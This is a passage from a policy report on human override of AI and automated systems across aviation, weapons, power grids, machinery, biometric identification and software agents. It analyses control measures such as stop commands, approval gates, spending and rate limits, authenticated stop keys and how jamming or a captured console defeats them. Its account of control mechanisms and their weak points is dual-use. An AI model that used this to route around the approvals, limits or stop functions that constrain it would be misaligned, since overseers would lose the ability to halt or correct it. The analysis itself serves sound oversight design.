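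The step from 2B to 3A matters most for overrides. At 2B, a pilot who notices that an AI system has set a route into a storm can change it. At 3A, she may be resting or busy with something else, and depends on the system to alert her when she needs to intervene. If the system doesn't detect the storm, it won't alert her, and she won't know to use her authority to override it.

The classification also doesn't show whether an override lasts. An AI function that resumed seconds after the pilot overrode it, as the software on the 737 MAX could, might appear to qualify for level 2B. An aviation standard therefore needs a separate requirement on how long the pilot's command stays in force.

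Someone also has to be on the flight deck to override the automation. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of an airliner's two pilots rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that flying this way in current cockpits can't be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, partly because the pilot flying alone may fall asleep or become incapacitated.

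## Weapons and other military systems

The EU AI Act excludes military AI, so the rules on overriding a weapon come from national policy and the law of war. The law of war already comes close to requiring an override. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Most countries have joined the protocol, but the United States has not.

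The duty to cancel an attack depends on what becomes apparent. If a missile sends back no picture after launch, nobody learns that a school bus has stopped beside the target, so nobody has a reason to cancel. The article doesn't expressly require weapons to send such a picture or to allow cancellation after launch.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is more specific. It replaced a 2012 version and may soon change again. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September), but no new text appears to have been published by early December.

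The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every shot, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes and corrects an American colonel who made this mistake in 2021.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one whose operator can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording ties the time limit to the harm, though the directive gives no figure in seconds.

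Not all autonomous weapons need such an override. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Operator-supervised weapons can skip these reviews if they defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, not people. A programme office can therefore avoid both reviews by building an override into such a weapon. This incentive is sensible if somebody checks that the override works in time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this waiver and the directive's ambiguous terms.

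All these weapons must complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If its link is jammed, it can't get that input, so it has to end the attack. But a weapon that has also lost satellite navigation may not be able to detect that it has left its area. The time limit is more dependable because an enemy can't jam a clock inside the weapon.

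The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate functions. This requirement doesn't mention weapons in flight, so a switch that works only before launch might satisfy it.

Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. After a software update, they must check that critical safety features still work. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states may require new operational tests of the whole system. If a weapon goes through senior review, engineers must also show before deployment that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming can protect people on later missions, but it can't stop an attack already under way.

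Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out that the directive once required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now requires it to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work as expected, but the directive doesn't state how much confidence is sufficient.

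Congress may go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would require autonomous weapons to have methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The military would have to record how systems selected their targets and keep a central collection of failures and near misses. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

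### Judgement or control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urges states to preserve such control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without that control.

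The two phrases can lead to different override requirements. Suppose a commander launches a drone that will spend an hour searching an area for enemy radar vehicles and attack any it finds. She has studied the area, knows what the drone can recognise and has judged the risk to civilians acceptable. Under the American phrase, that may be enough, even if she can't recall the drone. Many supporters of meaningful human control would also want someone to watch the search and be able to stop an attack.

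Others would accept limits in place of supervision if the limits were tight, because a commander's judgement becomes outdated as people move. During an hour's search, a bus travelling at 60 kilometres per hour could reach the drone's target from 60 kilometres away. If the drone searches for only ten minutes, the commander needs to consider traffic within 10 kilometres, which she may be able to check before launch. Short limits can therefore partly replace an override, and they don't depend on a radio.

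Neither phrase has an agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that its own phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason to avoid one fixed rule for both torpedoes and drones, but a weaker reason to have no rule for either, since the Pentagon could define the required judgement separately for each kind of weapon.

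NATO comes close to requiring an override. The "governability" principle in its 2021 AI strategy requires that users be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Pentagon has a similar principle. Neither principle covers a system that is working as intended when a civilian walks towards the target, and the trigger in the NIST framework has the same gap.

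**Britain** rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy allows this involvement to be either real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. It gives the example of a ship that may have to fire in defence against hypersonic missiles before a human could react.

**China** includes the lack of an override in its definition of the weapons that should be banned. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks lists five characteristics of these weapons, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started. A 2022 paper treats weapons with all five as unacceptable, but accepts highly autonomous weapons that commanders can suspend at any time. The ban would be very narrow, because a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a stop command, and the definition doesn't say how quickly that command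 must work.

### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its group of government experts has worked on a text for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

Under the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would have to ensure that somebody can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons have a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" means a state could choose a timer and no remote command. A timer that ends an attack after 20 minutes limits the damage from a lost weapon, but it would not protect a family that walks into view after five. The draft also called for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and it barred the weapon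 from significantly changing these parameters without human intervention.

Delegates also disagreed about the wording on human involvement. They had moved towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two rival phrases. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that a few participants wanted to strengthen this so that people always retain judgement and control.

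According to a UN transcript, the experts' chair said that they adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and that it included elements for a future instrument but no decision on the instrument's legal nature. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries involved at 128. Turkey's delegation said that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript.

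*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a treaty mandate on 21 November, because it decides by consensus and the United States, Russia and other major military powers were opposed. The experts instead have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it will be legally binding. Any international duty under the CCW to make these weapons stoppable is therefore at least two years away.

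### Missile defence in seconds

Defending against missiles leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. A radar 25 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water until it is about 30 kilometres away, because the Earth's curvature hides it. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives 33 seconds later.

Suppose the ship fires an interceptor that flies at the same speed as the missile and has to hit it at least 5 kilometres away. The crew must launch the interceptor by the time the missile is 10 kilometres away, which gives them 22 seconds from first detection. To leave time for a second shot, with 2 seconds to see whether the first missed, they have to fire the first within about 7 seconds. If 12 missiles arrive at once, an operator who has to approve every first shot gets about 0.6 seconds for each.

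An operator can still decide whether to switch the system into automatic mode, and can block fire in a sector where friendly aircraft are flying. She can also hold fire against a particular track if she has reason to doubt what it is. These overrides work best when the default suits the threat. Automatic fire may be the right default during a mass attack, but it is a poor one when there are many friendly aircraft and hardly any missiles.

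### The Patriot incidents of 2003

That second situation arose with the American Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and destroyed it with a missile. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot's software used rules written by engineers rather than machine learning, but its crews had much the same difficulty as people who supervise an AI system.

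The Tornado crew's deaths show that operators need more than time to override a system correctly. The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a power failure on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were under attack.

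The board concluded that the aircraft would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and hadn't focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. Their battery was also missing communications equipment that was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. The crew could stop the launch, but almost all their information about the target came from the same system whose classification they would have had to question.

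The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different mistake. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes crews keeping their launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches. When a false ballistic missile appeared on the screen, a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Standby had served as an override, and the crew removed it without realising that nothing else was preventing a launch. The warehouse robot's rule against going straight from "stopped" to "automatic" would have helped. A launcher that leaves standby should enter a mode in which a person has to approve the first shot.

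The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot had successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a low rate of classification errors matters. Software that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

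The board found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that the batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. An approval button alone would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did approve the shot.

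### When the enemy jams the link

A warehouse robot can stop when it loses the link to its operator, because nobody gains much from making it stop. In war, the enemy can cut the link by jamming it. If drones turn back whenever they lose contact, jamming keeps them from completing their mission just as shooting them down would. Suppose each side sends 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 70 on each side. A side whose drones turn back has 30 left on the mission, while a side whose drones continue autonomously still has 100.

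Armies are responding to this incentive. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and attack targets without a radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the groups of targets, but the drones could continue and detonate on their own if they lost the signal.

The 2012 version of the US directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets when it lost contact. The 2023 version dropped this rule, although a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would presumably count as autonomous and need senior review. An override standard should restore an explicit rule, which could depend on what the platform is doing when the link fails.

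| When the link fails | Fallback | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No target selected yet | Return, or land in a safe place | The enemy can keep drones away by jamming |
| Attacking a target the operator selected | Continue for a short fixed time | Nobody can stop the attack if a civilian appears |
| Searching for targets on its own | Stop selecting targets and leave | Jamming protects the enemy's vehicles |

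The middle row is harder to apply when the target is a group. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. The formation breaks up before the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. At 30 kilometres per hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its starting point, an area of 314 square kilometres. A drone that searches all of it is no longer attacking the formation the operator chose, and may find other tanks or tractors instead. The fixed time therefore has to start when the operator last saw the target, not when the link fails.

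Better links would reduce the problem. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cable limits how far the drone can fly.

### Capturing the override

An enemy who gains access to a weapon's override channel can use it to stop the weapon or, if the channel allows steering, to turn the weapon on its owners. The civilian rule that anyone may stop a machine would not work here, because it would let enemy soldiers stop the weapons aimed at them.

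A weapon therefore has to verify every command, including a stop. Encryption makes commands hard to forge, and a number that changes with each message prevents the enemy from replaying a recorded command. Neither helps if the enemy captures an operator's console with the keys still in it. The army then needs to cancel those keys on every weapon quickly, but weapons with jammed links won't receive the cancellation.

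If stopping a weapon and choosing a new target require separate keys, an enemy who steals the stop key can waste weapons but can't redirect them. Giving each drone its own stop key limits the loss to one drone per stolen key. But a commander who discovers a fault needs to stop all 500 drones at once, and sending 500 separate commands takes time. A single group command that requires keys from two officers would be a reasonable compromise.

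The stricter these checks are, the more often they block the real operator. If her key has expired or her console's clock is wrong, the weapon will reject her command, even in an emergency. Tests should therefore count rejected genuine commands as well as accepted false commands.

Some militaries decide that an override channel isn't worth the risk. Unlike test missiles, American nuclear missiles on duty can't be recalled or destroyed by command after launch, so all human control over them must come before launch. A common argument for this design is that an enemy who obtained the destruct codes could make the whole arsenal useless.

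### After release

Conventional weapons differ in how much control people have after firing them. Nobody can stop an artillery shell once it has been fired. The crew of an aircraft can sometimes steer a laser-guided bomb into open ground by moving the laser, and operators of some missiles and drones can call off an attack until seconds before impact.

An operator can abort an attack only if enough time remains before impact. Suppose a drone's video takes one second to reach the operator, she needs two seconds to recognise a child and one to react, and her command takes another second to reach the drone. The command then arrives five seconds after the child appears. If the drone needs three more seconds to turn away, she cannot save a child who appears less than eight seconds before impact. At 50 metres per second, the drone covers 400 metres in that time.

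Before beginning an attack, the drone's operator should also choose where it will crash if she aborts, because blowing it up over a market could be worse than letting it hit the original target. For a shell or an unguided rocket, which can't be diverted after firing, a standard can only require people to check the target as late as possible beforehand.

### Software that proposes targets

Some AI used in attacks combines intelligence and suggests targets for people to approve. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover this software, which isn't part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software itself as a weapon system, because it can select targets and decide when to strike.

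When software suggests targets, an officer can override it by rejecting a suggestion, so it needs no stop button. But she needs time and independent information to judge each suggestion. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine each target independently. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, but she could hardly read a surveillance report on any of them. A rule for this kind of software should therefore require a minimum check of each target, including at least one source that the software didn't use.

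### Whether a supplier may keep influence

A commander may also have to worry that a company holds an override. In 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when the company asked for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

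A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

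The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The argument for this rule is strong where a supplier could intervene during an operation. If a company can switch off a model from its own servers, it could do so by mistake, or an enemy could break into the servers and do it. Soldiers under fire also can't wait for a contract dispute to end. But a supplier may be the first to learn that its model has a dangerous fault, and its engineers may know best how to correct it. The memorandum still lets the supplier warn the government and offer an update for it to approve.

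Refusals trained into the model are harder to classify. If the military runs its own copy on a closed network, the supplier can no longer change it, but the copy may still refuse certain tasks. The military can find many of these refusals in testing and plan around them or choose another model, which it can't do when a supplier changes the model during a battle. A standard could ban unapproved remote changes and require suppliers to disclose known refusals before delivery.

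### Whether militaries should share a standard

Allies have a practical reason to agree on how overrides work, because pilots in a coalition depend on another country's operators to hold fire. It was an American battery that shot down the British Tornado. A Danish officer may also have to stop a drone that an Estonian unit launched. If "hold" means "abort attacks in progress" on Danish consoles but only "don't start new attacks" on Estonian ones, she may believe she has cancelled a strike that is still going ahead. Common terms and commands would also let one manufacturer's test results count in several countries.

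The need for secrecy is a serious objection to a published standard. If the standard required every drone to turn back after losing its link for ten seconds, an enemy would know exactly how long to jam. Allies can avoid this by publishing the required functions but keeping figures such as the time limit secret. NATO members already do something similar with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The equipment follows a common technical standard, but the codes are secret.

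A standard that also bound adversaries would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can remove a stop function minutes after they have checked it. A state that kept its overrides could then lose to one that secretly removed them. This is a good argument against relying on a treaty alone. But whatever the enemy does, working overrides can prevent losses like the two friendly aircraft that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003.

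Some critics of autonomous weapons object that a standard would make weapons they want to ban look acceptable. Ben Green raised a similar objection to oversight of government algorithms, and the same remedy would help here. Armies would have to show, in trials with jamming and tired crews, how often operators stop a wrongful attack in time. They could not field the weapon if operators failed too often.

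## Deciding which systems must have an override

A weapon whose operators can't stop a wrongful attack in time needs another safeguard, or it should stay out of service. The same choice applies to civilian systems. A law that required a human override on every AI system would burden harmless systems and create false confidence in those that act too fast for anyone to stop.

### Five criteria

Some official texts already sort systems by risk. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, lists factors the European Commission must consider when it decides which kinds of machine need a stricter assessment before sale. These include how severe and how reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how often they are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. For software, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic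 AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also uses severity and reversibility. It describes how the automation company Dayos scored its IT requests on both, and on whether a person could realistically review each step.

These lists don't cover what the person knows or what state the system ends up in, and both matter for an override. A standard could use five criteria:

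- How severe is the harm that the system could cause?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Does the time budget allow a person to act?
- Does that person know something that the system doesn't?
- Is there a safe state, and how long does it last?

People need more protection from an AI system when the harm it can cause is severe or hard to reverse. A person with an override can provide that protection only if they have time to act, know enough to judge the situation independently, and can put the system into a safe state. A film recommender needs no special override, because a viewer loses nothing by ignoring a bad suggestion. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had some time to act but lacked independent knowledge of the target.

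A standard can require an override without treating it as a substitute for other safeguards. An emergency stop that prevents one injury in ten may well be worth its small cost, but it doesn't justify leaving out a guard rail. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, but only as a backup to other safeguards. It exempts machines on which the stop wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. A heavy flywheel without a brake would take as long to stop with an emergency stop as with the normal stop control.

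The table applies the criteria to seven systems, with illustrative times.

| System | Worst harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Time for a person to act | What a person may know | Safe state | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin pump | Death; no | Minutes, with an early alarm | She is about to go for a run | Preset rate, for some hours | Patient can suspend delivery; automatic limits on doses |
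| Driverless taxi | Death; no | Seconds before a crash, minutes in a blocked road | Smoke in the car, a person trapped underneath | Standing clear of traffic | Automatic braking; a stop for passengers and fire crews |
| Ship's missile defence | Loss of the ship or a friendly aircraft; no | About 7 seconds for the first shot | Where friendly aircraft are flying | None during an attack | People choose the mode and block sectors beforehand; a command to hold fire |
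| Power grid control | Long blackout, deaths; only partly | Under a second for a fault, hours for a plan | A repair crew is on the line | Manual operation, if there are enough staff | Automatic protection for faults; override of plans and switching |
| Warehouse robot | Crushing injury; no | 4.5 seconds at 2 metres per second | Someone is behind the curtain | Usually standing still | Fence or detection of people; a stop as backup |
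| Remote biometric identification | Wrongful arrest; only partly | Usually minutes | The person's papers show another identity | Taking no action on the match | Approval by two people before anyone acts |
| Software agent with company access | Stolen data, lost money; often no | Under a second for one action | The order makes no business sense | Access withdrawn, fixed rules take over | Limits on access; approval of irreversible actions; a stop |

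Most of these systems need a main safeguard other than a real-time override. If a hazard develops too fast for a person to stop but sensors can recognise it reliably, automatic protection works better. If sensors can't do so reliably, people can limit the damage beforehand, for instance by capping a robot's speed or an agent's spending.

Sometimes neither a stop button nor remote supervision is enough. Suppose a hospital on a remote island wants a surgical robot to operate with no surgeon present. Stopping and continuing may both be dangerous halfway through a cut, and a surgeon watching over a satellite link can't clamp a bleeding artery. The hospital shouldn't use the robot for that operation.

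### Power grids and Montana's law

A power grid needs both automatic protection and human override because its hazards develop at very different speeds. Suppose a 60-hertz grid loses a tenth of its generation, and its spinning generators store enough energy to supply its full output for 4 seconds. The frequency at first falls by 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 hertz per second, so it drops half a hertz in about 0.7 seconds. Automatic relays may have to disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, and no operator could decide that in time.

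The same operator has hours to reject a switching plan for the next day. She may know from a phone call that a repair crew is still working on a line that the plan would switch back on. She needs an override for that decision, and the software must not reverse it.

Turning off the AI doesn't make a power grid safe, because somebody still has to run the grid. If the AI adjusts 300 substations and four operators can each take control of five per hour, switching all of them to manual control takes 15 hours.

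As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to test a policy for keeping the facility running without the AI, and review that policy every year. The second duty was probably more valuable, because a power company can't meet it without trained staff.

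Neither duty became law. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The section sets no deadline, so an AI system could control a substation for months before the policy exists. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

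The policy must take into account a recognised framework. One option is NIST's, which calls for ways to disengage a system that departs from its intended use. Another is "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a misprint for 42001, the international standard on managing AI. A power company that considers NIST's framework may decide to build an override, but the law doesn't require one.

Montana dropped the shutdown requirement, but Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the law, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

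Even the duty to write a policy may not apply to much grid software. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits the duty to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the term for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The Montana definitions also exclude AI intended for a narrow procedural task, and a power company could argue that adjusting a transformer is such a task.

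The amendment may also make a later override rule harder to defend. The introduced bill barred government restrictions on private computing unless they served a compelling public interest, and it listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example. The enacted definition of a compelling interest lists only the risk management policy. Because the list isn't exhaustive, the state could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it could no longer cite shutdown as a listed example.

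### Industrial machinery

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. For autonomous machines, the regulation relies more on limits and automatic protection than on people. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must keep the machine within a defined task and movement space.

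The regulation also requires that such a machine can be corrected "at all times" to keep it safe, but doesn't specify who makes the correction or how quickly it must take effect. An operator's stop command would count, but a manufacturer might argue that a software update the following week does too.

Autonomous mobile machines, such as the warehouse robot, must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a person gives orders remotely. A manufacturer therefore can't use the operator's stop button to justify a robot that fails to detect people. The regulation's general section on stopping, which contains the emergency stop rules, doesn't apply to a mobile machine's travel.

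The regulation allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. An operator who steers the machine with a joystick would count as a driver, and the separate rules for remote-controlled machines would apply. This division makes sense because a supervisor who glances at a screen every few minutes isn't watching closely enough to steer.

One condition on the supervisor's powers seems to be a drafting mistake. The machine must accept the supervisor's commands only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this covers stopping as well as starting. If a robot's camera froze, the robot would have to reject her stop command, even though the loss of view is a strong reason to stop it. When the Commission or a standards committee sets the details, it should apply the condition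 only to starting and moving.

### Remote biometric identification

When software recognises someone from camera images, people usually have time to check the match before anyone acts on it. A false match can lead to an arrest, and releasing the person later doesn't undo the hours in a cell. Approval beforehand is therefore better than an override afterwards. The AI Act requires this approval from two people, starting in December 2027.

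The check works well only if the two people judge independently. Suppose cameras at a station compare 100,000 faces a day with a watch list, and the software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000, producing 100 false matches. If each reviewer independently confirms 10 per cent of the false matches, both will confirm about one. If the second reviewer can see her colleague's answer and copies it half the time, both will confirm five or six.

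DIN's published contents pages for the draft European standard list one clause on mechanisms for reviewer independence and another on technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs. If the final text requires the software to withhold a match until both people have confirmed it, a hurried officer won't be able to skip the check. The Act alone places the duty on the organisation using the system, and its staff could break the rule without the software stopping them.

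EU or national law can waive the two-person check in policing and border control, where a false match may do the most harm. The best argument for a waiver is speed, since a suspect may board a train before a second officer has checked the match. A standard could allow one trained officer to approve a brief identity check on the spot but still require two before an arrest.

Reviewing facial recognition matches doesn't help the other people whose faces the cameras scan, and an override can't restore their anonymity. The AI Act bans police from using these systems in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions, instead of relying mainly on human control.

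### Software agents with access to company systems

Official guidance on AI agents is recent and voluntary. Singapore presented the first version of its framework in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May. In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes plans for voluntary guidelines and research on how agents prove their identity, but no rules on overriding agents.

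IMDA warns that agents act so fast that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Constant requests for approval also tire people, so IMDA prefers limits built into the system. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block access to it, because telling the agent in the prompt not to use it is less reliable.

Limits can also make an override more useful. If a manager needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the purchasing agent, and the firm can tolerate at most 30 wrong orders, the agent should place no more than three orders a minute. Without that limit, it could place thousands before she stopped it.

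IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour. If the approvers are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can ask for a written justification for both approvals and rejections, so that approving isn't the easier choice.

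Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's example, divided its IT requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30 per cent | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
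| 10 per cent | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos treats every action in the largest tier as fully reversible, which is doubtful. An engineer can cancel a password reset or withdraw access, but if the agent gave access to an impostor, the impostor may already have copied the customer database. The later audit might reveal the mistake but would not recover the data. A standard should judge reversibility by an action's worst effect, and by that measure some access requests belong in the tier that needs an engineer's approval.

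Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an AI agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total for the bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. If salaries come to 200,000 dollars and the limit is set 5 per cent higher, the agent can overpay by at most 10,000 dollars in total. It could still pay one employee too much and another too little, so somebody has to check the individual amounts before the transfer.

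Approving each step a coding agent takes can become tedious. Tencent's CodeBuddy lets users permanently approve a type of command for a project, but prompts them again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. This reduces interruptions, but users then depend on software to detect when an approval should no longer apply.

### One standard or several

These systems need such different safeguards that standards bodies and lawmakers have to decide whether a single standard can cover them. They could write one standard for all AI, a separate standard for each sector, or a common core to which each sector adds its own values.

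Germany's commission for occupational health and safety and standardisation (KAN) represents employers, employees, federal and regional governments, and accident insurers. Its *Standardization of AI* (2025) argues that sector committees, such as those for machinery, should wait for the generic AI standards and refer to them wherever possible instead of writing their own AI requirements. KAN considers it essential that standards not contradict each other, and a single source for AI requirements would help. For example, a manufacturer whose robots work in both factories and hospitals would not have to satisfy two definitions of "override".

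A machinery committee that followed this advice when KAN published it in May 2025 would have waited 15 months for even a draft of the standard on human oversight, which appeared in August 2026. A generic standard also can't set limits such as stopping times, because they depend on the machine. Two seconds may be enough for a warehouse robot to stop but far too long for a machine that closes on a worker's hand.

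Sector committees know their sectors' hazards and can set such limits, but they define terms differently. For example, the medical standard on closed-loop devices uses "fallback" only for a response to a detected fault, so a rule copied from it into another sector might not cover a person overriding a working system. Committees with little AI expertise might also miss problems that another sector has already solved, such as software resuming control by itself.

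EU lawmakers have moved machinery towards the sector approach. *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises this for taking AI in machines out of the AI Act's horizontal framework. But the digital omnibus that made the change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps a link to the general standards. Until machinery has its own harmonised AI standards or specifications, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the machinery law's AI requirements. A recital also calls on the Commission to request standards that build on both the AI Act's standards and the sectors' own.

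A common core seems the best arrangement for overrides, because the functions and tests are similar across sectors while the values differ:

| Element | Common core | Examples of sector values |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How to calculate the time budget, and how to test whether people meet it | At least 10 seconds for a driver to respond to a takeover request; 2 seconds for a robot to stop |
| Authority | Each command has a known source, and a valid stop takes priority over movement | Anyone may stop a robot; only a verified operator may stop a drone |
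| Safe state | The provider states what it is, how long it lasts and who may end it | Standing still; a preset insulin rate; circling for 15 minutes |

KAN's position allows this to some extent. A robot's stopping time is a requirement for the machine, whether or not it uses AI, so a machinery committee could set it without writing an AI requirement.

KAN would be less willing to let a standard regulate the people who use the override. It wants AI standards to address mainly providers, and to cover operators only in the narrow respects the AI Act defines. This is partly because EU law fully harmonises product safety but sets only minimum requirements for safety at work, which member states can exceed. A European standard that fixed the length of an operator's shift could conflict with stricter national rules.

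But an override can fail because of staffing even when the product is faultless. The standard could instead require the provider to state the staffing assumed in its tests, for example one operator for every three robots and a break every hour. National workplace law could then require the employer to match those conditions or show that another arrangement is equally safe. The requirement on providers would fit in the draft European standard's clauses on specifying deployers' oversight measures.

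KAN wants providers to ensure that an AI component's wrong decisions can't make the whole product unsafe, and it wants the system to switch to a safe state if the overall risk becomes too high. It doesn't call for human override as such. Its priorities are right for fast machines, but they give less protection where only a person can recognise the problem, such as when the grid operator knows about the repair crew.

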